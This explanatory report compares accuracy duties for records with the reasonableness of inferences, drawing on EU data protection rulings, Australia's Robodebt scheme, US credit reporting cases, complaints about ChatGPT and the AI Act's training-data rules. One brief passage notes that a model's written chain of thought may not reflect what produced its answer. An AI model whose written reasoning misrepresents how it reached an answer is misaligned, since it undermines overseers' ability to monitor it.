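# Accurate Inputs and Reasonable Inferences in AI Oversight Standards

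## What an AI inference is, and where oversight can check it

An AI inference is a new, probable claim that a computer system derives from the data it receives. For example, a bank's system might use an applicant's income and repayment history to predict that the applicant will default, and a hospital's system might use a scan to produce a likely diagnosis. The claim goes beyond the data, so it can be false even when all the data is accurate.

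Many of the rules for such systems concern the data. Data protection law obliges organisations to keep accurate records about people, and newer AI laws set quality standards for the data developers use to build a system. The law has dealt less with whether a system's conclusions follow from the data. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that the European Court of Justice has consistently confined data protection law to the input stage. According to the paper, people in the EU have some control over how organisations collect and process their data, but very little over how organisations evaluate it.

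### From record to decision

Several steps link a fact about a person to a decision about that person. A record is a stored piece of information, such as an applicant's salary. To build a lending system, a developer gathers training data, which consists of many records about past borrowers and how each loan ended. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that turns inputs into an output. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished model applies. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) quotes a definition of machine learning as the automated discovery of correlations between variables in a dataset, often to make predictions. To use the model, the lender enters a new applicant's record, the model returns a forecast, and the lender grants or refuses the loan.

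(Engineers also call the running of a trained model "inference". Lawyers use the word for the claim that comes out, which is the sense that matters for oversight.)

Chatbots and other language models usually go through further training. Developers often use a separate model, called a reward model, to score the language model's answers, and adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read this text as well as the input and the conclusion, but it may not reflect what produced the answer.

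| Link | In a loan application | Check an overseer can place there |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The applicant's salary on file | Compare the entry with payslips |
| Training data | Past loans and how they ended | Look for errors, gaps and missing groups |
| Learned model | The pattern that ties salary and history to default | Test it on unfamiliar cases; inspect its workings or its written reasoning |
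| Inference | "This applicant will default" | Count how often such forecasts come true; assess whether this one follows from the evidence |
| Decision | Refusal of the loan | Review by a manager, a tribunal or a court |

Passing a check at one step of an inference does not show that the next step is sound. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer applies the pattern to one applicant, takes a forecast of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence, and rejects the application. The forecast may be accurate, but it does not measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or for better offers. Even an accurate forecast that an applicant will leave early does not by itself justify rejecting them.

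### Facts and framework

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not define an inference. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no definition in the case law either, so they assembled one from the law of evidence, philosophy and the dictionary. They treat "opinion" and "inference" as the same thing. Both are assertions about an entity that someone reaches by applying an "interpretative framework" to known facts about it to produce "new, probable facts". The framework can be a doctor's training, a legal test or an algorithm.

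An inference can therefore fail because of its facts or its framework. The two scholars give the example of a clinician who diagnoses broken ribs by smell. Even if the clinician described the smell perfectly, the diagnosis would be worthless, because smell is no guide to broken ribs. Frameworks also vary in how reliable they are. Most people trust a doctor's diagnosis over a layperson's, and the law does too, since it punishes people who pose as doctors. The scholars argue from this that duties of accuracy apply to inferences as well as facts, which other lawyers dispute.

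One of their cases shows how an inference can appear to confirm itself. In *Khelili v. Switzerland*, which reached the European Court of Human Rights, police found business cards on a woman, inferred from them that she was a prostitute, and entered the label in their records. The inference was wrong. The two scholars also consider what would have happened if the file had not shown where the label came from. Any other agency that opened it would have taken the label for a fact, and a clerk who then checked a second database against the first would have found that the two agreed.

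Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules people wrote. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's definition has no such limit, which makes it more useful for oversight. A one-line formula from a government department is as much an interpretative framework as a neural network is, and one of the best-documented failures of automated inference came from such a formula.

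### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme commonly called Robodebt. It aimed to find people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving social security. Australian law ties the benefit to income in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings fortnightly, but the tax office held totals from employers for a year or some other long period.

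The scheme bridged that gap by averaging. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people referred for investigation by an earlier inquiry, lists the steps. The department spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the department invited the person to rebut "the inference" of under-reporting. It demanded repayment from anyone who failed to rebut it.

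A person might earn $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, at $2,000 a fortnight, and spend the year's other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The person truthfully reports zero for each fortnight on benefit, and the tax office correctly records $26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads that income evenly over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or $13,000 altogether. The debt would be a different sum, the benefit the department thought it had overpaid because of that income.

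More generally, if someone earns S over the year and spends n fortnights on benefit, the apparent undeclared income is

n × S/26 − (income reported for those n fortnights).

For a person who reports honestly, this is zero only if average earnings on benefit equal average earnings over the whole year. People tend to claim benefits when they have little or no work, so the second term is small and the result is positive. The errors therefore tended to disadvantage recipients rather than cancel out across the population. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

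Deanna Amato was one such student. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) in her case, she worked for a café during the 2011–12 tax year, began full-time study in February 2012, and claimed a student benefit from March. Years later the department averaged her $24,811 in café earnings over the whole year, at roughly $950 a fortnight, and used that figure to recalculate her entitlement for 21 March to 26 June 2012. It sent its letters to an address she had left in 2014. Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019) reports that the result was a debt of $2,754, which she first learned about when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87.

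IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who noted that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system" and took the inquiry's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. Amato's file complicates that reading, because by 2018 there was one. A compliance officer ran the calculation, telephoned her twice without an answer, and looked through her payment history and recorded earnings before approving the use of the averaged figure. The officer's manual did not require any evidence that she had earned the money evenly. It allowed the officer to use the tax office's data or income that someone had already verified, but not the fortnightly amounts that Amato herself had reported, unless a conversation with her confirmed them. This rule about the quality of inputs was defensible on its face, but it set aside her own fortnightly reports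 and kept an annual total that could not show what she earned in any given fortnight.

The government conceded before a full hearing. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders, with both sides' consent, that the debt was invalid. *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, in The Canberra Times, quoted the orders as finding "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of equal fortnightly income. This finding concerns the inference drawn from the tax data and does not depend on any error in the data.

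A class action followed. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million. He declared such debts invalid where the government relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate, nor any other evidence for its assumption. He also noted that about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaging by May 2017, and that the government kept using it. Documents that emerged later led to a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, in addition to the first, which Justice Beach approved in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). According to that judgment, the unlawful debts totalled at least $1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million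 from some 381,000 of them.

The documents came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes. According to its report, the scheme "neither produced accurate results nor complied" with the law on calculating income. The inquiry also established that the weakness of the averaging step was visible from the start. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the legislation, and policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging.

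Outside oversight also failed at first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address the neglected step by calling on departments to document the basis for the assumptions behind such measures, as well as for the inputs, and to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

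### Three senses of being right

"Accurate" can mean several things, and Robodebt illustrates the difference. Record accuracy means that a stored item matches the fact it is meant to record, as the $26,000 in the worked example does. Statistical accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct over many cases. Robodebt's was poor, since the Royal Commission found its results frequently wrong. But statistical accuracy describes the system as a whole, so it cannot establish whether one person owes money.

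A reasonable inference draws on relevant and acceptable data, by a method reliable enough for how the inference is used. An averaged income might be a fair reason to ask someone for payslips, but it is a very poor reason to take their tax refund. In the 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy thought the claims of some class action members were weak. They had answered a Robodebt letter with payslips or bank statements, and the department had worked out a debt from those. Averaging had prompted the inquiry in their cases, but the debt rested on evidence about actual earnings.

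These senses can come apart in every direction.

- **Good data, bad inference.** This is the worker with $26,000 and 13 honest zeros.
- **Bad data, sound inference.** An officer collects a payslip for each fortnight and applies the legal test correctly, but the employer has put the wrong date on one of them. The debt is false. The remedy is to correct the payslip and run the same method again.
- **A correct conclusion, badly reached.** For some people in the class action, the department later recalculated the debt without averaging and found that they owed at least as much as it had already taken. The original decisions were still invalid, because nothing in the court's declaration turns on whether the sum happened to be right.
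- **A wrong conclusion, well reached.** A lender with good data and a well-tested model puts an applicant's risk of default at 2 per cent. The applicant has an accident, loses the job and defaults. As Mukundan and colleagues observe, an unlikely outcome can follow a warranted forecast.

An overseer who only checks records will accept the $26,000 and catch the misdated payslip. One who only counts correct results will treat averaging as correct for everyone who happened to owe the money, and will count the accident as an error by the lender. Neither checks the framework. Over thousands of cases a bad framework will often show up in the error rate, which is a good reason to count results. But this happens only after the demands have gone out, and only if somebody establishes the truth in enough cases.

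### Inferences that can and cannot be verified

Whether an inference can be verified depends on what it claims. A system might infer "This applicant is a homeowner" from a postcode and spending habits, and a clerk can check it in the land register. Nobody can verify "This applicant will default within five years" on the day of the decision, because the outcome is still in the future. Wachter and Mittelstadt class both predictions and opinions as inferences of low verifiability. They treat those that feed important decisions as high-risk, and propose a right to reasonable inferences for this group.

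Some forecasts can be checked later, as when a lender makes a loan and eventually learns whether the borrower repaid it. But when a forecast leads the lender to refuse the loan, nobody ever learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Mukundan and colleagues raise the same problem for hiring, where employers mostly observe the performance of the people they hired. For a label such as "lacks diligence", there may never be an agreed fact to check it against.

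Robodebt's inferences were easy to check. In 2018, an employer's pay records or a bank statement could have shown what Amato had earned in a given fortnight of 2012. The department left that work to recipients, many of whom had great difficulty producing payslips from years before, according to the 2021 judgment. It then treated their silence as confirmation. Even when a claim can be verified, someone has to verify it, and it matters a good deal whether that duty falls on the agency with the data-matching system or on recipients who may no longer have the records.

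Even a conscientious lender cannot look up whether an applicant will default. When the forecast is made, anyone checking it can examine only its grounds: which data were used, how reliable the method has proved, and whether the method suits this applicant.

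## Accuracy duties for records about people

A loan applicant in the EU who suspects a mistake in the lender's file can rely on two provisions of the GDPR. Article 5(1)(d) requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 16, as Silva Gomes (2025) explains in *Data subject rights in the era of AI*, the applicant can require the controller to correct inaccurate data and to complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding the applicant's own statement.

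The accuracy rule in data protection law exists to stop organisations from misjudging people based on false information. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace it to the first national data laws of the 1970s and say it has changed little since.

### Accuracy depends on purpose

The GDPR does not define accuracy. EU regulators have explained it as "accurate as to a matter of fact", which is clear enough for a date of birth. For most other data, how accurate it must be depends largely on the controller's purpose. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a sequenced genome with a few tiny errors in every million data points. An organisation that uses the genome only to identify someone can ignore them. (A clinic looking for one particular mutation could not.) Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, add that a film recommendation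 does not need to be nearly as accurate as a decision about a loan or a university place, because a mistake does the person much less harm.

Whether true information is complete also depends on the purpose it is used for. Silva Gomes imagines a record that someone faced proceedings over a debt. The record is true, but an investigation later found that somebody else owed the money, so a lender who sees only the proceedings will draw the wrong conclusion. Silva Gomes would class the record as incomplete, so the person could insist on having the investigation's finding added.

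Robodebt's annual totals were accurate for taxing a year's income but at best incomplete for working out a fortnightly benefit. On Silva Gomes's reading, a person with GDPR rights could have asked the department to add the fortnightly amounts. A purpose-based test of accuracy therefore extends slightly beyond the record, since it involves comparing the data with the controller's purpose. It is much harder to say whether the test also covers the controller's reasoning, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has given answers that are difficult to reconcile.

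### The asylum officer's analysis

The CJEU first answered this question in *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), which lawyers usually call *YS and M and S*. The case arose under the 1995 directive, which had nearly the same accuracy rules as the GDPR that later replaced it.

Dutch immigration officers wrote an internal document, the "minute", to explain each draft decision on an asylum application. It set out the applicant's name, date of birth, nationality, religion and other details, and what the applicant had told the authorities. The legal analysis that followed ran from a few sentences to several pages and might explain why the officer did or did not believe the applicant. Until July 2009 the minister released minutes to anyone who asked. He then stopped, on the grounds that handling the requests took too much work, that applicants often misread the analysis,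 and that officers had begun to write less down.

YS, whose application had failed, asked for the minute, as did M and S, who had received permits without being given reasons. M had a particular interest in the analysis because the permit rested on the risk M would face if expelled, and a Dutch court thought the minute might show why M did not also count as a refugee.

The CJEU held that the facts about the applicants in the document were their personal data, including facts that appeared within the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had assessed the applicant's situation and applied the law to it. Applicants could check the facts and have the authority correct them, but the Court held that the analysis was not open to such a check. Giving applicants access to the analysis would serve a right to see administrative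 documents, which the directive did not cover. A full and intelligible summary of the facts was enough to satisfy the right of access.

The Court followed its Advocate General, Eleanor Sharpston, who gave it an independent opinion before it ruled. Panopticon's *Legal analysis of individual’s situation is not their personal data* (2013), a post on an information law blog, quotes her main example. She wrote that someone's weight might appear in kilos or in subjective terms such as "underweight" or "obese". She accepted that such assessments may sometimes count as personal data, but said that the steps of reasoning that lead to them do not.

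In Sharpston's example, the label is "obese", which clinics commonly apply when a person's weight in kilos divided by the square of their height in metres is 30 or more. If a man's file gives his weight as 95 kilos and his height as 1.75 metres, the result is 95 / 1.75², or about 31, so the file calls him obese. If he is really 1.85 metres tall, the result is about 28, and correcting his height removes the label. But if both measurements are right and he is a heavily muscled rower, the label gives a poor picture of his body fat even though there is no measurement to correct. The error is in using weight and height to judge fatness in someone like him, which is one of the steps of reasoning that Sharpston put outside the law.

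She still thought such reasoning should be open to review. According to Wachter and Mittelstadt, she accepted that applicants had a valid interest in knowing which circumstances had counted in the decision, but thought an independent court should review the decision itself. After the ruling, an asylum seeker could use data protection law to correct her recorded nationality, but would have to use an immigration appeal to argue that an officer had wrongly disbelieved her.

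### The examiner's comments

Three years later the same court took a broader view of what counts as personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam in strategic finance for the fourth time in 2009. He challenged the result without success, then asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants for all the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his script, which it said was not personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed and refused to investigate. Nowak's case eventually reached the Irish Supreme Court, which referred the question to the court in Luxembourg.

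In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU ruled in Nowak's favour, holding that personal data can include opinions and assessments as long as they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. His exam answers met that test, and so did the examiner's comments on them, even though the comments were also information about the examiner.

If exam answers are personal data, a candidate might ask to "rectify" the wrong ones. The Court addressed this worry by judging accuracy against the purpose for which the answers were collected. An exam is meant to establish what the candidate knew on the day, and errors help show that, so a script full of mistakes is an accurate record of a weak performance.

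The Court then gave three examples of real inaccuracy. Someone might mix up the scripts and attribute another candidate's answers to Nowak, part of his script might go missing, or the comments might "not accurately record the examiner's evaluation" of his answers.

In the example about the comments, the Court checked whether the written comment matched the examiner's view, not whether that view matched the quality of the answer. If an examiner thinks an answer deserves four marks out of ten and writes down a four, the record is accurate by this standard, even if every other examiner would have given it eight. Wachter and Mittelstadt quote Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General in the case, as saying that such comments would not need correcting even if the evaluation in them "were not objectively justified".

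### Whether an opinion can be inaccurate

Wachter and Mittelstadt's claim that the Court confines data protection law to the input stage rests largely on these two judgments. *Nowak* treated opinions as personal data, they argue, but gave people very little power over them. Candidates can see the examiner's comments and check that the script is theirs, but they cannot use Article 16 to show that the examiner was wrong. Wachter and Mittelstadt find the same limit in *Bavarian Lager* (2010), an earlier case about a beer importer's request for EU documents. There the Court distinguished data protection rules, which protect private life, from access rules, which exist to make official decisions transparent.

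They think the limit makes some sense. It would be odd for a data protection authority to re-mark accountancy papers or decide asylum claims, and other bodies already hear those complaints. Someone who applies for a loan is also asking the bank to judge her, so a right to rewrite the judgment would defeat the point of applying. But they worry about the private sector. An asylum seeker can go to court and an exam candidate can appeal to the examination board, but a company that scores its customers often has no comparable procedure, and it is fairly free to judge people as it likes, apart from laws against discrimination.

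Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue instead that the accuracy principle already covers opinions. They mainly respond to an objection from the legal scholar Tobias Herbst and others that an opinion depends on interpretation, not on an objective reality, and so can be neither accurate nor inaccurate. They reply that some interpretative frameworks are more reliable than others, and that the law already makes such comparisons. Medical negligence law, for example, holds doctors to methods that their profession accepts. Since the GDPR does not require perfect accuracy, a regulator need only ask whether a framework is "accurate enough" for its context. Where a field has its own standards, as medicine does, the regulator can use them.

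They also argue that the principle should cover opinions, because a false opinion can harm someone just as a false fact can. A poor credit score may prevent a person from getting a mortgage and then from renting a flat, if landlords use the score to judge reliability. One objection is that the duty would be superfluous, since insurers and lenders already lose money on bad predictions. The authors answer that this is true only in some sectors, and that a superfluous duty does no harm. Free speech raises a more serious objection. In *Kusbaszewski v. Poland*, the European Court of Human Rights protected a local councillor who had publicly accused his colleagues of money laundering. A strict duty of accuracy would make such accusations very risky, so the authors would require less accuracy in political debate than in a credit file.

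The wording of the GDPR favours Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius. Article 16 applies to "inaccurate personal data", with no exception for opinions, and *Nowak* confirmed that opinions can be personal data. An advisory body of EU data protection regulators took a similar view in 2018, telling controllers that people could seek to rectify a profile or score as well as the data behind it, though its guidance does not bind the courts. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius use the asylum officer's analysis as an example of an opinion, but they do not address the Court's statement that the applicant could not check its accuracy. On current case law, Wachter and Mittelstadt have the stronger argument, though they accept that a future court might extend rectification to the content of assessments.

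Judging whether a framework is accurate enough can also be difficult in practice. Dimitrova (2021), in *The rise of the personal data quality principle*, finds the argument for covering opinions convincing where a recognised professional standard exists, as it does for a medical diagnosis. She doubts that every framework has one, and gives the example of profiling travellers and suspects by risk indicators that officials choose themselves. For some subjective material, the law does not attempt a comparison with a standard. When police hold a witness statement, Dimitrova explains, EU law takes accuracy to mean that the witness made the statement, not that the statement is true.

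### Predictions and inferred emotions

Häuselmann and Custers reject Wachter and Mittelstadt's narrow reading of Article 16. They accept that people should not be able to rewrite exam answers, an asylum officer's legal analysis or a pure value judgment, but they would let people rectify any other inference about them. They also criticise an Advocate General who, in a later case on credit scoring, described rectification as a remedy for errors in the data behind a score. They write that the Court "rightly did not follow" him. This overstates the Court's support for their view, since the case concerned a different article and, as their footnote acknowledges, the Court did not deal with rectification.

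They argue for the broad right but show that it would do people little good. Someone who asks for a correction generally has to supply evidence. They derive a standard of "objective verifiability" from a range of European cases, under which the person must prove that the replacement data is accurate. The cases concerned matters such as a date of birth, the date a pupil left a school roll and a recorded ethnic identity. The CJEU has since considered the burden of proof in *Deldits* (2025), where a transgender refugee asked Hungary to correct the gender in its asylum register. It held that the authorities could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but could not insist on proof of surgery. This test is more forgiving, but it still assumes that there is a fact to be proved.

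A person may have no evidence with which to correct a prediction. An applicant whom a lender rates as likely to default can send payslips to correct a wrong salary figure, but she has no document showing that she will repay. Häuselmann and Custers cite Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove, who conclude that such predictions are neither true nor false when an organisation makes them, so what matters is whether they are fair. Häuselmann and Custers disagree. They think accuracy in data protection law is a matter of degree and purpose, so a prediction could in principle fail the accuracy test, but they see a problem in that nobody has said what the test requires.

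Records of emotions are hard to correct. If interview software records a job applicant as angry and she says she was nervous, the employer can refuse the correction because her statement is subjective, not objective evidence. Yet only she knows how she felt, and the software's result may be much weaker evidence than her statement. Häuselmann and Custers cite a study in which eight commercial systems for reading emotions from faces were between 48 and 62 per cent accurate.

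Given that figure, the accuracy principle could be used without relying on the applicant. Under Article 16, she has to prove how she felt on a single afternoon. Article 5 places a duty on the employer, which as controller is also responsible for showing that it complies. A regulator could therefore ask the employer why a system with that error rate is accurate enough for hiring, without establishing how anybody felt. This is the most promising version of Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument, though it needs a regulator willing to set a threshold.

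People may also never find out what an organisation has inferred about them. Companies often treat inferences as trade secrets, and Häuselmann and Custers report that many withhold them even when someone formally requests access. They propose reversing the burden of proof, so that a controller would have to correct or stop using a disputed inference unless it could show that its own interests prevail. This would help people who cannot prove an inference wrong. But because the test weighs interests, a company with a strong enough interest could keep using an inference without showing that it was sound.

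### How the UK regulator treats inferences

The UK kept the accuracy principle when it left the EU. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that in 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office was telling organisations it would "usually be obvious" whether personal data was accurate. Its guidance is more careful about opinions. Under it, an opinion does not become inaccurate just because the person disagrees with it, or even because it later proves wrong, but the record must make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose.

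The Commissioner's March 2023 guidance on AI applies the same idea to AI systems. Organisations should mark an AI system's inferences as statistical guesses, and record where the data came from and which system produced them. If they later discover that the data was wrong or the system flawed, they should record that too. These precautions help prevent people from mistaking a guess for a fact, the danger that *Khelili* illustrated, but labelling a guess correctly does not make it well founded.

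The guidance covers the quality of the guess separately, as statistical accuracy. An AI system can comply with the accuracy principle without being right every time. But an organisation that uses one to draw inferences about people must make sure it is right often enough for the purpose, or the processing would be unfair. The Commissioner therefore expects someone to examine the framework, but mainly as a matter of fairness.

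### Credit reports in the United States

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs agencies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords. It requires them to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. Because the duty concerns procedures, an agency that reports a false debt may escape liability if its procedures were reasonable. An agency with careless procedures cannot defend itself by showing that it was right about most people.

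Agencies have often argued in their defence that a disputed entry was technically correct. In *Pinner v. Schmidt* (1986), a credit report carried the words "Litigation Pending" beside a man's account with a paint company. He was suing the company, but any lender would have assumed that the company was suing him. The federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states held that a jury could find the agency negligent for leaving the entry so misleading. In the EU, Silva Gomes would presumably call the same entry incomplete.

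In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer refused to sell it to him after seeing his credit report. The credit agency, TransUnion, had added an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. TransUnion compared only first and last names, although it also had dates of birth. The name in the credit file and the name on the list could both be accurate, but the inference that they belonged to the same man was false.

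Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury found that TransUnion had failed to follow reasonable procedures. In the Supreme Court case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the company argued that its alerts were not literally false because they had identified only potential matches. The Court found that the alerts could still cause harm similar to defamation, and it allowed the claim to proceed for the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses. The others could not sue in federal court over the matching because nobody outside the company had seen their alerts.

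The duty of reasonable procedures thus exposed a weak inference that checking each record would have missed. It helped that the method was simple enough for a jury to understand and that the truth was easy to establish. The duty binds the agency that compiles the report, but does not require the lender who reads it to reach a sensible conclusion.

### False statements by ChatGPT

Unlike a loan forecast, a language model's false statement about a person is often easy to disprove, but there may be no entry to correct. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, has tested this in two complaints against OpenAI.

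noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. A date of birth is among the easiest personal data to verify. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block certain outputs only by also suppressing other information about the person.

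The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. A man with no public profile had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI displays a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argues that the warning cannot excuse a breach of the accuracy principle.

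By the time of the second complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb considered the problem unresolved because the false information might remain inside the model. The Austrian authority had passed the first complaint to the Irish regulator in September 2024 because OpenAI now served European users through an Irish company. The Irish regulator was still handling that complaint in March 2025.

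How accurate a generative model's output must be also depends on its purpose. In a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the UK Commissioner suggested that a model that helps game designers invent storylines need not produce accurate statements, but one that summarises customers' complaints must. A general-purpose chatbot fits neither description because it both writes fiction and answers factual questions. Someone who asks it who a named man is still wants a factual answer, and readers cannot tell from a general warning which parts of that answer to doubt.

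### What a finding of accuracy establishes

When a regulator or court finds that a record is accurate, it establishes that an entry matches what it represents closely enough for a particular purpose. This rules out many injustices, including mixed-up exam scripts, missing pages and debts that belong to someone else. If the entry is an opinion, the *Nowak* approach establishes only that the examiner held that opinion. The equivalent for an AI system is that the model produced the output on file.

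Suppose a lender's file gives an applicant's salary as €38,000 and her risk of default as 30 per cent, with a note that the risk is a model's estimate. Her payslips show the same salary, and the lender's logs show that the model returned 30 per cent for her. Every entry is accurate, and the note would satisfy the UK Commissioner's advice on labelling. But an inspector could confirm every entry without examining how the lender built the model or how well it works for people like her, and whether her salary and other data support the 30 per cent figure depends on both.

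## Quality duties for training data

The lender's 30 per cent figure came from a model trained on records of earlier borrowers. Article 10 of the AI Act contains the EU's main rules on the quality of such records. Other regulators also see good training data as a way to make outputs reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) gives examples from the UK and Belgian data protection authorities, and argues that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy in general.

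### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that scores borrowers, ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits, as well as safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. They cover the training data, the validation data that developers use to tune a model, and the test data for measuring its performance. For a system that involves no training, such as a set of rules that experts wrote, only the test data has to comply.

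Article 10(2) lists what a provider's data practices must deal with. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, a provider of a credit-scoring system must:

- consider its design choices, where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it;
- manage the labelling, cleaning, updating and combining of the data;
- formulate its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent";
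- assess whether it has enough suitable data;
- look for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them;
- identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

The third item is Article 10(2)(d). Under it, a lender might write that it records a default after three missed payments and assumes that these borrowers could not afford their loans.

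The provider must also keep technical documentation. Under Annex IV of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original AI Act, this documentation must describe the datasets, their origin, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must also describe the main design choices, including their rationale and assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise.

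Article 10(3) requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, required error-free data without this qualification, although hardly any large dataset is free of errors. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article still leaves the qualification out. Datasets must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. Article 10(4) adds that they must reflect the setting where the system will operate, so loan records from Lisbon may be poor training data for a lender in rural Finland.

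A bank that buys a scoring system has a much lighter duty. Article 10 sets no requirements for organisations that only use a system, according to the *Data and data governance guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. A different article requires them to ensure that the input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose.

### The delayed timetable

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU's stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

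Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers all copies of a given type and model, including those sold after that date. A company could launch a credit-scoring product in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting Article 10, provided it didn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

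### Standards for datasets

Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds for how many labels may be wrong or how closely a dataset must match a population. Technical standards are supposed to help with this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each European standard for the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

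No such standard existed for datasets in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the dataset standard, prEN 18284, and a companion standard on bias as still in development. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page about the project from the German standards body DIN, says the dataset standard will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

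To speed up this work, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced measures in October 2025 that let a late draft skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. If it does, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version. The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers a provider's quality management but not the detailed quality of its datasets.

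Providers can already use the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning, although it does not give them the presumption of conformity. Part 2 contains a model of data quality and ways to measure it. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, but CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) states that it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". A company could therefore follow Part 3 and still have to decide for itself what data quality is good enough.

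### Public summaries of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act instead requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, most providers must name the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content taken.

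The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement began a year later. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

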